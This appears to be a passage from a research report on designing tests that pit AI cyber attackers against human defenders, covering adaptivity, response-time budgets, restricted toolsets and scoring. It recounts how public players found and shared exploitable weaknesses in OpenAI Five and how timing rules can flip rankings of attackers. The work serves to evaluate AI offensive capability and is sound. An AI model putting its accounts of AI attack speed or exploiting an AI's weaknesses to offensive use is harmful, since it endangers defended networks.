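The most direct test of adaptivity is to start different attackers from the same state and compare what the defenders do. Prebot, Du and Gonzalez (2023) did this with simple programmed attackers in *Learning About Simulated Adversaries from Human Defenders using Interactive Cyber-Defense Games*. They recruited 120 people online, of whom 12 had more than five years' experience in network operations and security. Each person defended a simulated company network of seven machines. At every step, the player could monitor the whole network or choose one machine and analyse it, remove the attacker from it or restore it. Players could take their time, but each game ended after 25 steps. Each player faced the same attacker in all seven games, which always began from the same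 state. Apart from the simplicity of the network, this is close to bounded free play.

Players were randomly assigned to face one of two attackers. Beeline had the route to the company's most important server and went straight there. Meander had no prior information about the network and tried to take over every machine in one part of it before moving on. For about the first eight steps, both went after the same targets. Over the first ten steps, the two groups of defenders did not differ significantly in their use of any action. After that, people facing Beeline monitored more and people facing Meander removed more, and both differences were far larger than chance would explain. The opening steps work as a control, because if the groups had simply had different habits, the gap would probably have appeared from the start.

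This adaptation did not show up in averages over whole games. The type of attacker had no significant effect on how often people used any of the four actions. The final scores did not show it either. Players lost an average of 56 points per game to Beeline and 35 to Meander, in both cases about 35% of what a defender who did nothing would have lost (160 and 100 points). Testers who want to see adaptation have to look at the order in which players take actions.

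The difference after step ten may involve only choosing, because Meander tries to take over more machines and a simple rule like "remove the attacker from any machine that looks compromised" might also produce more removals against it. The change over the seven games is better evidence of revised beliefs. Against Beeline, players' losses fell and they increasingly acted before the attacker arrived, for example by protecting a machine it had not yet taken. Against Meander, neither change was statistically significant. Prebot and colleagues suggest that Beeline's direct route was easier to predict, but add that it also left more room for improvement.

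They also found that players who more often acted ahead of the attacker lost fewer points, with a rank correlation of 0.66. Part of that correlation is built into the definition, because they counted an action as proactive if it prevented a machine from being compromised or if it repeated an earlier success. Players had only four buttons, so they could be inventive only in when and where they pressed them.

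A test of AI attackers could copy this design but would lose the control period, because two AI attackers are unlikely to make the same first eight moves. Testers could instead have two groups of defenders face the same attacker, to see how much the groups' actions differ even then. Small samples are a problem here too. Suppose six of eight defenders disable the account against attacker A, and two of eight others do so against attacker B. If the attacker made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur about 13% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). The testers would have to combine many decisions from each session and account for the fact that one person's decisions are not independent.

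### After a deception comes to light

Testers can more easily see someone revise a belief when the belief was false. Suppose the attacker floods the company's website with login attempts to keep the analyst busy while it copies the contracts. She then discovers that the flood and the file-server login come from the same address. If she revises her view of the attack, she should spend less time on the website and more on the file server. The testers can count the alerts she opens about each in the 20 minutes before and after the discovery.

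But she might have turned to the file server at half past two anyway, because she had finished with the website. To rule this out, exercise control could make the clue available to half the defenders, chosen at random, at half past two and to the rest at three. If only the defenders with the earlier clue change their behaviour at half past two, the clue caused the change.

A weak reaction would still be ambiguous, because people often respond to deception in odd ways. *Toward Personalized Deceptive Signaling for Cyber Defense Using Cognitive Models* (Gonzalez, 2020) describes a game in which people playing insiders attacked their own organisation far more often than perfectly rational players would have. A cognitive model, which is a program that imitates human decision-making, accurately predicted their performance and biases. These players were attackers, but defenders may well have biases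 too. An analyst who keeps watching the website after the trick is exposed may therefore be showing an ordinary human fault unrelated to the limits. To find out whether the limits suppressed a reaction, the testers need to know how similar defenders react to the same discovery in free play.

### Predicting the next action

Testers can also write a rule from past sessions and see how well it predicts what defenders do next. Suppose the rule is that analysts disable an account once the intruder has copied 50 files, and only watch until then. If the rule is always right, the testers could replace the analysts with a script that follows it. The attacker would meet the same defence, and the test would cost less.

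This conclusion holds only if the rule also predicts correctly for attackers whose sessions weren't used to write it. A rule written from sessions with noisy attackers might predict perfectly for them but fail for a quiet one, the case where human defenders were supposed to be useful. So the testers should write the rule from sessions with some attackers and check it on sessions with others.

Some human defence does seem fairly easy to imitate. Prebot and colleagues expected people to do worse against Beeline because a cognitive model had done so in an earlier simulation. *Turing-like Experiment in a Cyber Defense Game* compares a model of the same kind with human defenders and suggests that they make similar decisions. Such a model learns as it plays, so it isn't a script in the sense used here, but testers could reset it and run it a thousand times. The comparison used a game against two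 programmed attackers, which is far from a realistic network with new AI attackers. If the model also matched people under those conditions, testers would have much less reason to recruit them.

An attacker can also learn a fixed defence. Moisan and Gonzalez (2017) give the example of a burglar who foresees where a homeowner will put the alarms and finds an easy way in, such as the front door. Human defenders have the same weakness if they follow the same predictable rule a script would.

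Poor prediction is harder to interpret than good prediction. Aref and colleagues think their players may have weighed losses more heavily than gains, but they acknowledge that a simple habit, "stay after a success, switch after a failure", would produce the same pattern. That habit predicts the next move poorly, though. After a success, it would have been right only 36% of the time in one group and 27% in the other. After a failure, it would have been right about nine times in ten, but only because it doesn't specify which of the other five points the player will choose. The players may have been reasoning about the attacker in ways that the rule misses, or they may have been clicking more or less at random.

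The testers could estimate how much is noise by putting the same defender in the same situation twice. Suppose the analyst disables the account with probability 0.7 and otherwise watches. She will make the same choice both times in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of such pairs, and no rule can predict her choice correctly more than 70% of the time in the long run, so a rule that reaches 70% cannot be improved. If she made the same choice in 90% of pairs, the best possible rule would be right about 95% of the time, and a rule that was right only 70% of the time would be missing something systematic.

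The behaviour it misses could be adaptation or a habit unrelated to the attacker, such as checking the mail server on the hour. The testers would still have to see whether that behaviour changes from one attacker to another. They would also have to disguise the repeated situation, since an analyst who recognises it may remember what she did before.

### What players found against OpenAI Five

Invention is harder to test for because it may be rare and nobody can say in advance what to look for. One large experiment bears on this, although its AI was not a language model and could not break into anything. In April 2019, OpenAI let the public play the video game Dota 2 against OpenAI Five, a system it had trained for the game. Thousands of people faced the same AI opponent under restricted rules and could try anything those rules allowed.

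In Dota 2, two teams of five fight to destroy a building in each other's base. Each player controls a character, normally chosen from 117. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five supported only 17 of them, and that OpenAI removed some items that let one player control several units at once. Just before the public matches, the system beat the world champions, OG, who had picked a line-up to exploit its supposed weaknesses, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*. OpenAI (2019) announced the public matches as a way to find out how exploitable the system was.

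Over four days, 3,193 teams played 7,257 games against the AI and won 42 of them. Berner and colleagues counted 3,140 games that people abandoned as wins for the AI. Without those, people won 42 of 4,117 games, or about 1%. The first human win came after 459 games, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. Only 29 teams won any games, and one of them won ten in a row.

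ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes how that team did it. The players pushed forward along separate paths and avoided group fights. They cut off the small computer-controlled soldiers that the AI needed to attack their base effectively. They used invisibility, which the AI handled badly, to strike buildings and escape. Once the AI's main building was exposed, they destroyed it quickly with items bought for the purpose, because the AI was slow to protect it. On Reddit and Discord, other players pooled the weaknesses they had noticed. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* adds that the system's learning was switched off, so a team that found a good method could keep using it.

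Splitting up to avoid fights is an ordinary tactic in Dota 2. The team worked out that this opponent could not cope with it, which is closer to revising a belief than to inventing a response. An earlier OpenAI bot, which played one against one, lost to a more unusual tactic. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* describes players who got dozens of computer-controlled soldiers to chase them around the map while the bot's tower slowly fell.

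So people found weaknesses in OpenAI Five even though the rules limited them to 17 of the game's 117 characters. Nobody knows how many more weaknesses they would have found with the full set, because OpenAI Five could not play that version. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports on a different AI system that played a similar game, *Honor of Kings*, with 40 characters. Top players won 2.3% of 642,047 games against it. Comparing the two systems doesn't show whether a wider choice of characters helps people win, because the game, the AI and the standard of the players were also different.

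The 29 winning teams were 0.9% of those that played. If the same share of defending teams could find a way to stop an AI attacker, a test with eight teams would have about a 7% chance of including at least one of them. Professional defenders might do much better, since the Dota 2 players were members of the public and most were probably not experts. They might also do worse, because an analyst may have only one afternoon, while the players had four days, immediate rematches and advice from strangers.

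If no defender invents anything in a limited test, the limits may not be the reason. Testers would learn more by collecting the unlisted responses that defenders have come up with in free-play exercises and checking whether the limits would permit each one. This wouldn't show whether anyone would think of those responses during the session.

### Adapting to the rules instead of the intruder

Even if all of these tests are sound, people in an artificial contest may be learning only the contest. Prebot and colleagues told players after every step how many points they had just lost, and paid a bonus based on the total. The network was the same in every game, and the attackers followed fixed strategies. Security teams don't work under these conditions. Players with more background in cybersecurity used the analyse action more and lost slightly more points. Both correlations were weak (0.23 and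 0.27 in size), and the paper reports them only in a footnote. One possible explanation is that careful investigation, which is good practice at work, wasted turns in this game.

The same thing could happen in a test with an AI attacker. A defender who knows that the session ends at five o'clock can disconnect the file server at ten to five, because nobody will need it afterwards. Disconnecting it stops the intruder and looks like a bold response to the attack in the log.

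Some of the change is of this kind, as the objection says, but testers can estimate how much by varying one thing at a time. If the rules stay the same and the attacker changes, any difference in behaviour must be due to the attacker. In Prebot's experiment, both groups played the same game, so the difference after step ten can't be adaptation to the game alone. Testers can also keep the attacker the same and change an arbitrary rule, such as the finishing time. A large difference in behaviour then means that defenders are adapting to the rules. Testers can easily fix the problem with the finishing time by not telling defenders when the session will end.

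What people learn over several games is less clear. Those who improved against Beeline may have learned something about how intruders move through a network, or just memorised one route. Prebot and colleagues kept each player with the same attacker throughout. Switching players to an unfamiliar attacker after the seventh game would have helped to separate the two explanations, because only general knowledge should carry over.

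Real security teams also adapt to rules. For example, an analyst whose manager counts closed alerts will probably close more of them. A defender who works around a limit in the test is therefore behaving realistically if her employer imposes a similar one, and the attacker's score reflects conditions it would meet in practice. If the limit exists only in the test, the score partly reflects how well the attacker's timing happened to fit the rules. Testers could get some idea of whether defenders were reacting to the attacker or to the limit by asking them, straight after the session, why they took each important action. People's accounts of their own reasons are unreliable, but "it started copying faster" and "I had one disconnection left" are different enough answers to be worth recording.

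## Response-time budgets

A response-time budget can be a minimum delay before a response takes effect, a deadline for deciding, a cap on actions per hour or a limit on the length of the session. Each limits the defenders' time but removes a different kind of variation, and some also remove judgement that the test needs. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* distinguishes time pressure, which sets a maximum time for a decision, from time delay, which sets a minimum. It also distinguishes a limit on each task from a limit on a whole set of tasks.

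### One alert under four rules

Suppose an attacker takes over an accounts employee's computer, and the monitoring software raises an alert at 2:10. With no rule on response time, the analyst reads the login records, phones the employee and decides at 2:19 to isolate the computer from the rest of the network. It is offline at 2:20, ten minutes after the alert. A slower colleague would take the same steps, decide at 2:25 and have the computer offline at 2:26.

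Under a minimum delay of 20 minutes, no isolation takes effect before half past two. This removes the six-minute difference between the analyst and her colleague, but they still have to judge whether the alert is real and which computer to isolate. The analyst can also use her spare minutes to look for a second stolen account, or cancel the command if the employee rings back with an innocent explanation. A third person who needs 35 minutes would still be slower than both of them.

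Response time has to be counted from the alert. If each person instead waits 20 minutes after sending the command, the computer goes offline at 2:39 for the analyst and 2:45 for her colleague, so both are slower but still six minutes apart. Exercise control also has to check when the computer actually goes offline. Nyberg and colleagues counted a defence as active from the moment a defender sent the command, but some commands never ran, for instance because a message queue was full.

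With an eight-minute deadline, the analyst has to choose by 2:18. She has read the login records but hasn't reached the employee, so she decides without the fact that would settle the matter. The deadline prevents long deliberation and reduces the difference between quick and slow people, but it does so by limiting what they can learn before they decide. The organisers also have to specify what happens if nobody decides in time. The computer could stay connected, in which case the colleague has lost his chance to act, or a script could isolate it without a human decision.

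People may also miss deadlines far more often than they act before a required delay ends. *Social setting, intuition, and experience in lab experiments* (2015) reports an online cooperation experiment in which 64% of the participants who had to decide quickly took too long, while only 2% of those who had to wait answered too early. Reading the problem took about six of the ten seconds allowed, so that deadline was unreasonably short. But a cyber range would probably have a milder form of this problem, because software can delay a command but can't make an analyst decide in time.

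*ContextBuddy* (2025), an experiment on AI help for people who check intrusion alerts, gives a rough idea of which deadlines are too short. Without AI help, participants took an average of 187 seconds per alert, with a spread of 120 seconds. If that spread is the standard deviation for single alerts, and the times follow the skewed (lognormal) distribution common in such data, a three-minute deadline would cut off about 41% of decisions and a five-minute one about 14%. The analyst would need longer because she has to choose a response as well as classify the alert.

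Under a cap of three disruptive actions per hour, the analyst's options depend on what she has already done. Suppose she reset a password at 1:35 and blocked an outside address at 1:50. She has one action left until 2:35 and must decide whether to use it on this alert. The cap makes her prioritize more strictly than she would at work. It also reduces the difference between people who act on everything and people who rarely act, but it doesn't change their speed, so she is still six minutes ahead of her colleague.

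The organisers need to define an action. One of the AI defenders that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested changed every password in a domain with 22 user accounts, which could count as one action or as 22. The cap should apply over a rolling hour, or a defender can take three actions at 2:58 and three more at 3:01. It should also be low enough to constrain defenders. The automated defenders in the experiment by Nyberg and colleagues could act once every 30 seconds, or 120 times an hour, but even the most active chose to act in only 15% of its decisions, which is at most 18 actions an hour.

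An attacker can also exploit a cap on responses. If defenders are allowed three responses an hour, an attacker that sets off three convincing false alarms leaves them unable to respond for the rest of that hour. Real intruders do create distractions, but a real security team can still act after three responses. A clumsy attacker could also use up the cap by accident, and its noisiness would then raise its score.

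A session limit, such as a four o'clock end, doesn't change how the analysts handle this alert. The analyst still isolates the computer at 2:20 and her colleague at 2:26, and each decides how long to spend on it. That freedom is worth keeping because dividing time between alerts is part of an analyst's job. *The BCD of response time analysis* cites an experiment in which people with one limit for a whole set of tasks gave more time to the harder ones.

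The session limit mainly removes differences in how long people work and how tired they get. *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, a face-matching experiment, also set a time limit because people otherwise differ in how long they spend on the task. The paper adds that trained operators don't normally work under such strict limits.

### What hurrying does to judgement

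Nobody seems to have published an experiment on how time pressure changes how security analysts respond to an intrusion. The nearest evidence, from other tasks that involve searching and judging, suggests that deadlines reduce accuracy. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, participants were right 90.4% of the time under low time pressure and 83.7% under high. Accuracy fell by 9.4 percentage points when there was something to find and by 4.0 when there was nothing. If time pressure affects analysts the same way, a deadline would increase missed intrusions more than it would increase the isolation of uncompromised machines.

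*How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* covers a task closer to an analyst's work, because participants had to look things up. They answered clinical questions first unaided and with no time limit, then with a search tool for medical literature under low, medium or high time pressure. The groups did about equally well unaided, but with the tool 64.7% of answers were right under low pressure and 41.0% under high. A deadline probably does the most damage when an analyst needs to gather evidence before deciding. She can still choose from the handbook, but she has little chance to revise her idea of what the attacker wants.

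A deadline that most people would meet anyway may not avoid this. In *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?*, a 20-minute limit on a test of abstract reasoning was comfortable for most participants but still lowered accuracy by about a third of a standard deviation compared with no limit. Halving the limit to ten minutes lowered accuracy a little further, but that difference was not statistically significant.

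The effect of time pressure is sometimes small and sometimes mixed. In *Email fraud*, it made people only slightly worse at judging whether emails were fraudulent. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), a review, describes an experiment in which people who tested software by hand achieved less overall under time pressure, but more for the time they spent.

A deadline may also change how defenders use an AI assistant. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) studied 316 people who made decisions with or without an on-screen timer. People who saw the AI's advice before forming their own view were quicker and relied on it too much, whether or not they had a timer. Under time pressure, a mixture of early and late advice also led to more over-reliance than late advice alone, and to lower accuracy than the other arrangements. The paper calls this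 evidence limited. If a deadline leads defenders to approve whatever the assistant suggests, the test measures the attacker against the assistant rather than against the human defenders.

A minimum delay therefore seems safer than a deadline, because it evens out the defenders' speed without reducing their time to think. However, the length of the delay can determine the result.

### When the delay decides which attacker wins

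Suppose an attacker needs 20 minutes on average to move from one machine to the next, with a standard deviation of five minutes. It is noisy, so each machine it takes raises an alert at once, and the defenders isolate that machine as soon as the rules allow. Once the attacker has reached the next machine, it no longer needs the old one. The session lasts two and a half hours. (All these numbers are invented.)

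If the defenders may isolate a machine after 10 minutes, the attacker escapes only when a move takes less than half the usual time. That happens about 2% of the time, so the attacker nearly always ends with one machine. If the defenders have to wait 40 minutes, the attacker has always left a machine before they isolate it, and ends with about eight. The attacker's skill and the defenders' judgement are the same in both cases.

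With a 20-minute delay, each move has an even chance of succeeding. The attacker takes two machines on average, but half the sessions end with one and an eighth end with four or more. The standard deviation is 1.4 machines, nearly twice what it is with a 40-minute delay. Small differences in the attacker's timing decide the outcome, so the limit makes results less repeatable, although it was meant to make them more so.

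A second attacker needs 60 minutes for each move, but it is so quiet that the alert doesn't appear until 55 minutes after it takes a machine. The defenders then have five minutes to act. All three rules make them wait longer than that, so this attacker takes three machines under each one.

| Delay before isolation | Fast, noisy attacker | Slow, quiet attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1 machine | 3 machines |
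| 20 minutes | 2 machines on average | 3 machines |
| 40 minutes | about 8 machines | 3 machines |

The quiet attacker looks more dangerous at delays of 10 and 20 minutes, and the fast one at 40. With these numbers, the ranking reverses at about 22 minutes, so organisers who chose delays of 20 and 25 minutes would publish opposite rankings. The outcome depends on how long each attacker stays on a machine after its alert, which is 20 minutes for the fast one and five for the quiet one. Real analysts wouldn't always act at the first permitted moment, which would blur the point where the ranking changes but not necessarily remove it.

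Session limits can have the same effect, as some results from Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues show. On their smaller network, with a defender on one web server, the attacker took its first flag after 53 minutes when the defender ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and after 38 minutes when it ran on alias2-mini. When the session ended at 60 minutes, the attacker had four flags in both cases. Had it ended at 45 minutes, only the Opus defender would have looked perfect. On the larger network the order was reversed, with the first flag taken after 34 minutes against Opus and 47 against alias2-mini. The attacker finished with 18 flags against each, but in a 40-minute session only alias2-mini would have looked perfect. These timing differences may well be luck, but a shorter session would have made them look like a clear result.

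A session limit can separate attackers as well as defenders. Neither Astra model failed a completed run on Zero Energy, but Help Net Security gives median times of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. With a 24-hour limit, GPT-6.2 Astra would have finished more than half its runs and GPT-6 Astra fewer than half. A five-hour limit would have cut off even GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes according to Engadget.

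Nyberg and colleagues set their sessions at two hours because their attack tool needed about that long to reach its goals when there was no defence. Their score added up harm for as long as the attacker held each machine, so a machine taken in the last few minutes added almost nothing. This may be one reason why, against the more direct of the two attack settings, the three human defenders scored slightly worse on average than no defence at all (2,956 against 2,883, where lower is better). Nyberg and colleagues instead attribute the good score for no defence to their scoring, which heavily penalised shutting machines down, and to the attack, which took few valuable machines.

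Testers should report results for several budgets. One long session can give the scores for every shorter session length, provided that testers record when each step happened and the defenders didn't know when the session would end. Each minimum delay needs its own sessions, because both sides might have acted differently under another delay. With two attackers, eight defenders and three delays, a fully crossed test takes 48 sessions, compared with 16 for a single delay. The testers could save sessions by giving each defender only one of the delays, still against both attackers, but each delay would then have only two or three defenders.

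### How fast intruders and defenders are

Records of real incidents can help organisers choose which delays to test. Security companies often report breakout time, which CrowdStrike defines as the time from an intruder's first access to its movement onto another system. This is the real counterpart of the 20 minutes in the example. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) gives an average of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025, with a fastest case of 27 seconds. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* (2026) reports an average of 34 minutes and a fastest case of four minutes, based on figures from ReliaQuest, another security company.

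The agreement between the two companies' figures makes an average breakout time of about half an hour more credible. But both companies sell protection against fast attacks, and the average excludes intruders who never reach a second machine, because they have no breakout time.

Data theft usually takes longer. Palo Alto Networks' *Adversaries leverage AI to accelerate attacks, exploiting identity weakness and enterprise complexity* puts the time from first access to theft at 72 minutes in the fastest attacks. SecureWorld's *The Machine-Speed Mandate* defines these as the fastest quarter of intrusions in 2025 and gives a figure of 285 minutes for the year before.

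*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes a growing divergence between fast criminals and patient spies in the incidents that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025. Some criminals break in and then hand their access to another group. The median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds. Intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days across all cases and 122 days in espionage cases. If AI attackers differ even partly in this way, a single response delay could easily favour one kind of attacker.

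These figures describe people who attack with varying amounts of AI help, and Kutscher doesn't regard 2025 as the year when breaches became the direct result of AI. A rough figure for an AI attacker working alone comes from the undefended corporate network in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, where Opus 4.6's better session averaged one machine every 23 minutes. The actual pace was slower if that session built on the earlier one. Newer models may be faster.

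The figures for defenders vary even more. ReliaQuest says that its customers contain an attack in four minutes on average with AI and automation, and in 16 hours without. A year earlier, it gave the manual figure as 6.3 hours. The difference is probably due largely to which customers and incidents the company counted. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) suggests that manual response is slow because human decisions and approvals typically take up most of the total time, while carrying out the response may take several minutes.

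AI defenders can also be slow. In the two-organisation scenario in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the Opus 4.6 defender took 32 minutes to detect the attacker and another 16 to block it.

Testers might reasonably use three delays: five minutes for a team with automated containment, half an hour to roughly match the average breakout time, and two hours for a slow team. If the attackers also take about half an hour to break out, the half-hour delay needs the most sessions because its results will vary the most. A 16-hour delay would outlast most sessions, so testers can represent a team that slow by running the attacker with no defence.

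### Stopping the clock for the defenders

Since people are slow and long runs are hard to staff, an organiser may want to pause the range and the attacker whenever an alert appears, and restart them once the defender has decided. In the experiment by Prebot and colleagues, the game similarly waited for the players at every step. Pausing completely removes the effect of differences in human speed and gives the analyst time to gather evidence.

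Stopping the clock while the analyst works also removes the attacker's speed from the test. Suppose two attackers are identical except that one needs two minutes to reach the next machine and the other needs 20. The analyst takes ten minutes to isolate a machine. In real time, the first attacker escapes and the second doesn't. If the clock stops while she works, she catches both on their first machine, and the test shows no difference between them even though the first is more dangerous to a real company.

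Testers may still want to pause the clock because a model's speed depends partly on the computers that run it, and the same model may run twice as fast next year without any gain in skill. Pausing lets testers compare the quality of the attackers' actions. They could run some sessions with pauses and some without, and if an attacker's lead disappears in the paused sessions, the lead was probably due to speed.

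Another option is to slow the attacker down. *BlueSTAR* (2026), which tests automated defence, adds an adjustable wait between reads of planted files in one of its attacks, so that defenders can interrupt it partway. The score then records a partial result, such as three files out of five. The added wait also shrinks the relative difference in speed between AI attackers. If the two attackers above each waited an extra 30 minutes per move, they would need 32 and 50 minutes, so the first would no longer be ten times as fast and the analyst would catch both.

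A better compromise is to pause the machines while the analyst thinks, then let the attacker run for a fixed ten minutes before her decision takes effect. The result then depends on the attacker's speed and not on hers: the two-minute attacker still escapes and the 20-minute one doesn't, however long she took to decide. But because she can think for as long as she likes, her decisions will probably be better than those of a real team under pressure. Connections may also expire during the pause, and an AI attacker that sees the time jump forward may infer that it is in a test.

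## Restricted toolsets

A restricted toolset can limit what defenders can see, what they can do, or both. Suppose the analyst may look only at login records. One intruder copies every contract on the file server, and another opens only the heating firm's contracts. She sees the same login at ten past two in both cases, so she will treat the two intruders alike, however good her judgement is.

Suppose she can see every file the intruder opens, but her only command disables an account. She works out that the second intruder is after the heating firm's login, then disables the account as she would have with the first. In the notation P(a | h), a limit on information reduces h, what she has seen, while a limit on actions reduces the choices for a. Either limit can make her look unadaptive in the log, but when only her actions are limited, she has still revised her beliefs. Testers could detect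 this by asking defenders to write a line every half hour about what they think the intruder wants.

Limiting what defenders can see is probably more damaging than limiting what they can do, because people can't revise their beliefs about things they never see. But defenders must also be able to act on their beliefs to affect the attacker. If an analyst can see everything but do nothing, the test measures how well people understand an attack rather than how well the attacker copes with human defenders.

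### One dashboard and two commands

The Swedish study that Nyberg and colleagues published in September 2026 restricted both. Each two-hour session used a fresh copy of a network with 37 virtual machines, built to imitate an organisation that tracks maintenance, buys spare parts and stores salary records. Simulated staff sent emails and opened files, and a simulated administrator sometimes logged in to other machines remotely, so many alerts had innocent causes.

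The attacker was Lore, an automated tool that chooses its actions with a mixture of machine-learning models and hand-written rules, not a frontier language model. Nyberg and colleagues designed the study to compare defenders, not attackers. They mainly wanted to compare two software agents, which had learned to defend by trial and error in a simulator, with a fixed rule and with no defence. The five people, all with experience of log analysis, were a small addition.

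Each defender had one dashboard of alerts and a web form with two commands. The first powered off a machine. The second blocked traffic between a machine and the other subnets (sections of the network), although machines in the same subnet could still reach it. Defenders could not reset passwords or phone employees.

The researchers meant to install monitoring software on the machine where Lore started, but a technical mistake left it out. As a result, the defenders couldn't see what happened on that machine or switch it off, so they could never fully expel the attacker. The researchers had also planned a command for removing user accounts, but they dropped it because Lore mostly takes over the root account, which has full control of a machine, and removing that account breaks the machine.

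Leaving out account commands would matter more in a test of AI attackers. If attacker A relies on stolen passwords and attacker B on software flaws, defenders who can only switch machines off or block them can stop B by isolating the machines with the flaw, but A's passwords still work on every other machine. A command to reset passwords would remove this bias toward A without breaking anything, as long as defenders can see which passwords the intruder has used.

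Commands can also affect what defenders see. In an early version of the experiment, the blocking command also cut off the monitoring software, so defenders could not see what was happening on a machine they had isolated. In another early version, the simulated staff switched machines back on after the defender had powered them off. Nyberg and colleagues fixed both problems, but an organiser could easily miss such problems and blame the defenders for the results.

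The researchers nearly made a similar mistake about the attacker, Lore. It was malfunctioning for a number of sessions, and they thought the defenders were stopping it. They discovered the fault only when they compared those sessions with sessions that had no defender. After that, they began each day by running Lore undefended to check that it worked. A test with AI attackers needs the same check, because a model that has lost its connection to the range looks much like one that the defenders have contained.

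### Two attack settings that came out level

Lore had two settings. In the "Guided" setting, it ignored machines that were not on the fastest route to the payroll server. In the "Exploratory" setting, it chose its targets more randomly and could use more techniques. Three of the five people faced Guided and two faced Exploratory.

The score counts harm at each 30-second step, with weights that depend on the machine. For example, while the attacker controlled the payroll server, it added 7 points per step to the attack cost, or 840 an hour. A defender who powered the server off added 5 points per step to the defence cost, or 600 an hour. Blocking the server's traffic added half as much.

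The table gives the average attack cost under each setting, in sessions with simulated staff. The last column and the discussion that follows are a secondary analysis of the published figures. Nyberg and colleagues did not use their data to examine how well each defence separates two attackers.

| Defender | Exploratory | Guided | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,875 | 2,883 | 7,992 |
| Fixed rule | 2,050 | 1,479 | 571 |
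| Trained agent | 1,815 | 1,435 | 380 |
| Agent trained with false alerts | 3,032 | 1,655 | 1,377 |
| People | 1,806 | 2,141 | −335 |

With no defender, Exploratory did almost four times as much harm as Guided, but against people it did slightly less than Guided. The human results were fairly consistent, with standard deviations of 356 for Exploratory and 497 for Guided, whereas the agent trained with false alerts had a standard deviation of 2,150 against Exploratory. But the difference between the two settings against people was only 335 points, with a standard error of about 380. The discriminating power is therefore about 0.9, too low to say which setting was the stronger attacker.

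Even with five people, chance is a poor explanation for a drop this large. If individual results are roughly normally distributed, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 1,650 points in Guided's favour to 1,000 in Exploratory's, and a gap of 7,992 is far outside that range.

The cause is much harder to establish, but it may be the toolset. Both commands are drastic, and once a defender has cut off the right machines, it may hardly matter how the attacker would have chosen its next target. The software defenders, which had the same two commands, also removed most of the difference.

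However, any competent defence might have done the same, whatever its tools. The study cannot tell these explanations apart because it had nobody defending the same network without the limits. It compared limited defence with no defence, but the second premise is about how limited defence compares with free play.

Differences between the participants might also explain the result, since nobody faced both settings. Within the Guided group alone, one participant's attack cost was 894 points higher than another's, more than twice the difference between the settings. If the two people who faced Exploratory were the better defenders, they would have hidden some of Exploratory's advantage. The consistency of the human results is also uncertain, because with only three people, a measured standard deviation of 497 is compatible with a true one anywhere between about 260 and 3,100.

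Timing is another possible explanation. Perhaps Lore took much the same few machines under both settings before anyone reacted, and most of the extra harm under Exploratory came later. That would fit with people reducing the attack cost by 83% against Exploratory but only 26% against Guided. Nyberg and colleagues have published their logs, so someone could check which machines Lore held when each person sent their first command.

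The organisers could test the toolset's effect directly by having eight people each face both attackers twice, once with the two commands and once with all the tools a security team normally has. That would take 32 sessions of two hours each, or 64 hours of defence. Each person would need four versions of the network, and the organisers would have to vary the order of both the attackers and the toolsets. If the gap between the attackers were large with the full toolset but small with the two commands, the restriction would have narrowed it.

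### Why the attacker's harm needs its own score

The total cost in the Swedish study is the attack cost plus the defence cost. This is a sensible way to judge a defender, who should not badly damage the organisation while protecting it, but a bad way to judge an attacker.

With simulated staff present, the trained agent held Guided to an attack cost of 1,435, half of what Guided achieved with no defender. But the agent shut down so much of the network that the total cost came to 13,205, compared with 2,883 for no defence. Scoring the attacker by total cost would make it look more than four times as dangerous when it had done half as much harm.

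The human totals were almost identical for Exploratory (2,875) and Guided (2,956), but the people who faced Exploratory allowed less harm by the attacker and caused more disruption themselves. The totals also depend on weights that the organisers chose. Against Guided, people did slightly worse than no defence because they prevented 742 points of harm by the attacker but caused 815 points of disruption. They would have broken even if the scoring had weighted the attacker's harm 10% more heavily.

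Attack cost alone has the opposite flaw, because defenders can bring it close to zero by switching everything off, much as the AI defenders did with their firewalls in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*. Testers should therefore publish both numbers. They could also give defenders a fixed allowance of disruption, so that every attacker faces a defence that has caused about the same amount of it.

The separate costs also show where people used their judgement. Against Guided, the fixed rule had a defence cost of 8,046 because it acted on every alert it recognised, while people had a defence cost of 815. Even with two blunt commands, people could decide which alerts to leave alone, and they decided far better than any of the software.

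Yet the attacker's score reflects hardly any of this skill. Against Exploratory, the attack cost was 1,806 with people defending and 2,050 with the fixed rule. Against Guided, the rule did better, with an attack cost of 1,479 compared with 2,141 for people. A tester who wanted only the attacker's score might not have needed human defenders. This comparison slightly understates how well the people did, because the rule caused about ten times as much disruption. If it had been as restrained as they were, it would probably have let the attacker do more.

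### Defenders who may only investigate and report

The strictest limit bars defenders from taking any action against an attack. MITRE, an American organisation that runs research centres for the federal government, set this limit when it tested 16 companies that are paid to monitor other organisations' networks. It assessed how well they analysed and described an intrusion in which its staff imitated OilRig, a hacking group thought to work for the Iranian government (MITRE, 2022). Iwuozor reported in *MITRE Expands Security Testing to Services, Deception Tools & More* (2021) that the rules prohibited the companies from preventing or repairing anything. MITRE also did not tell them in advance which group it would imitate.

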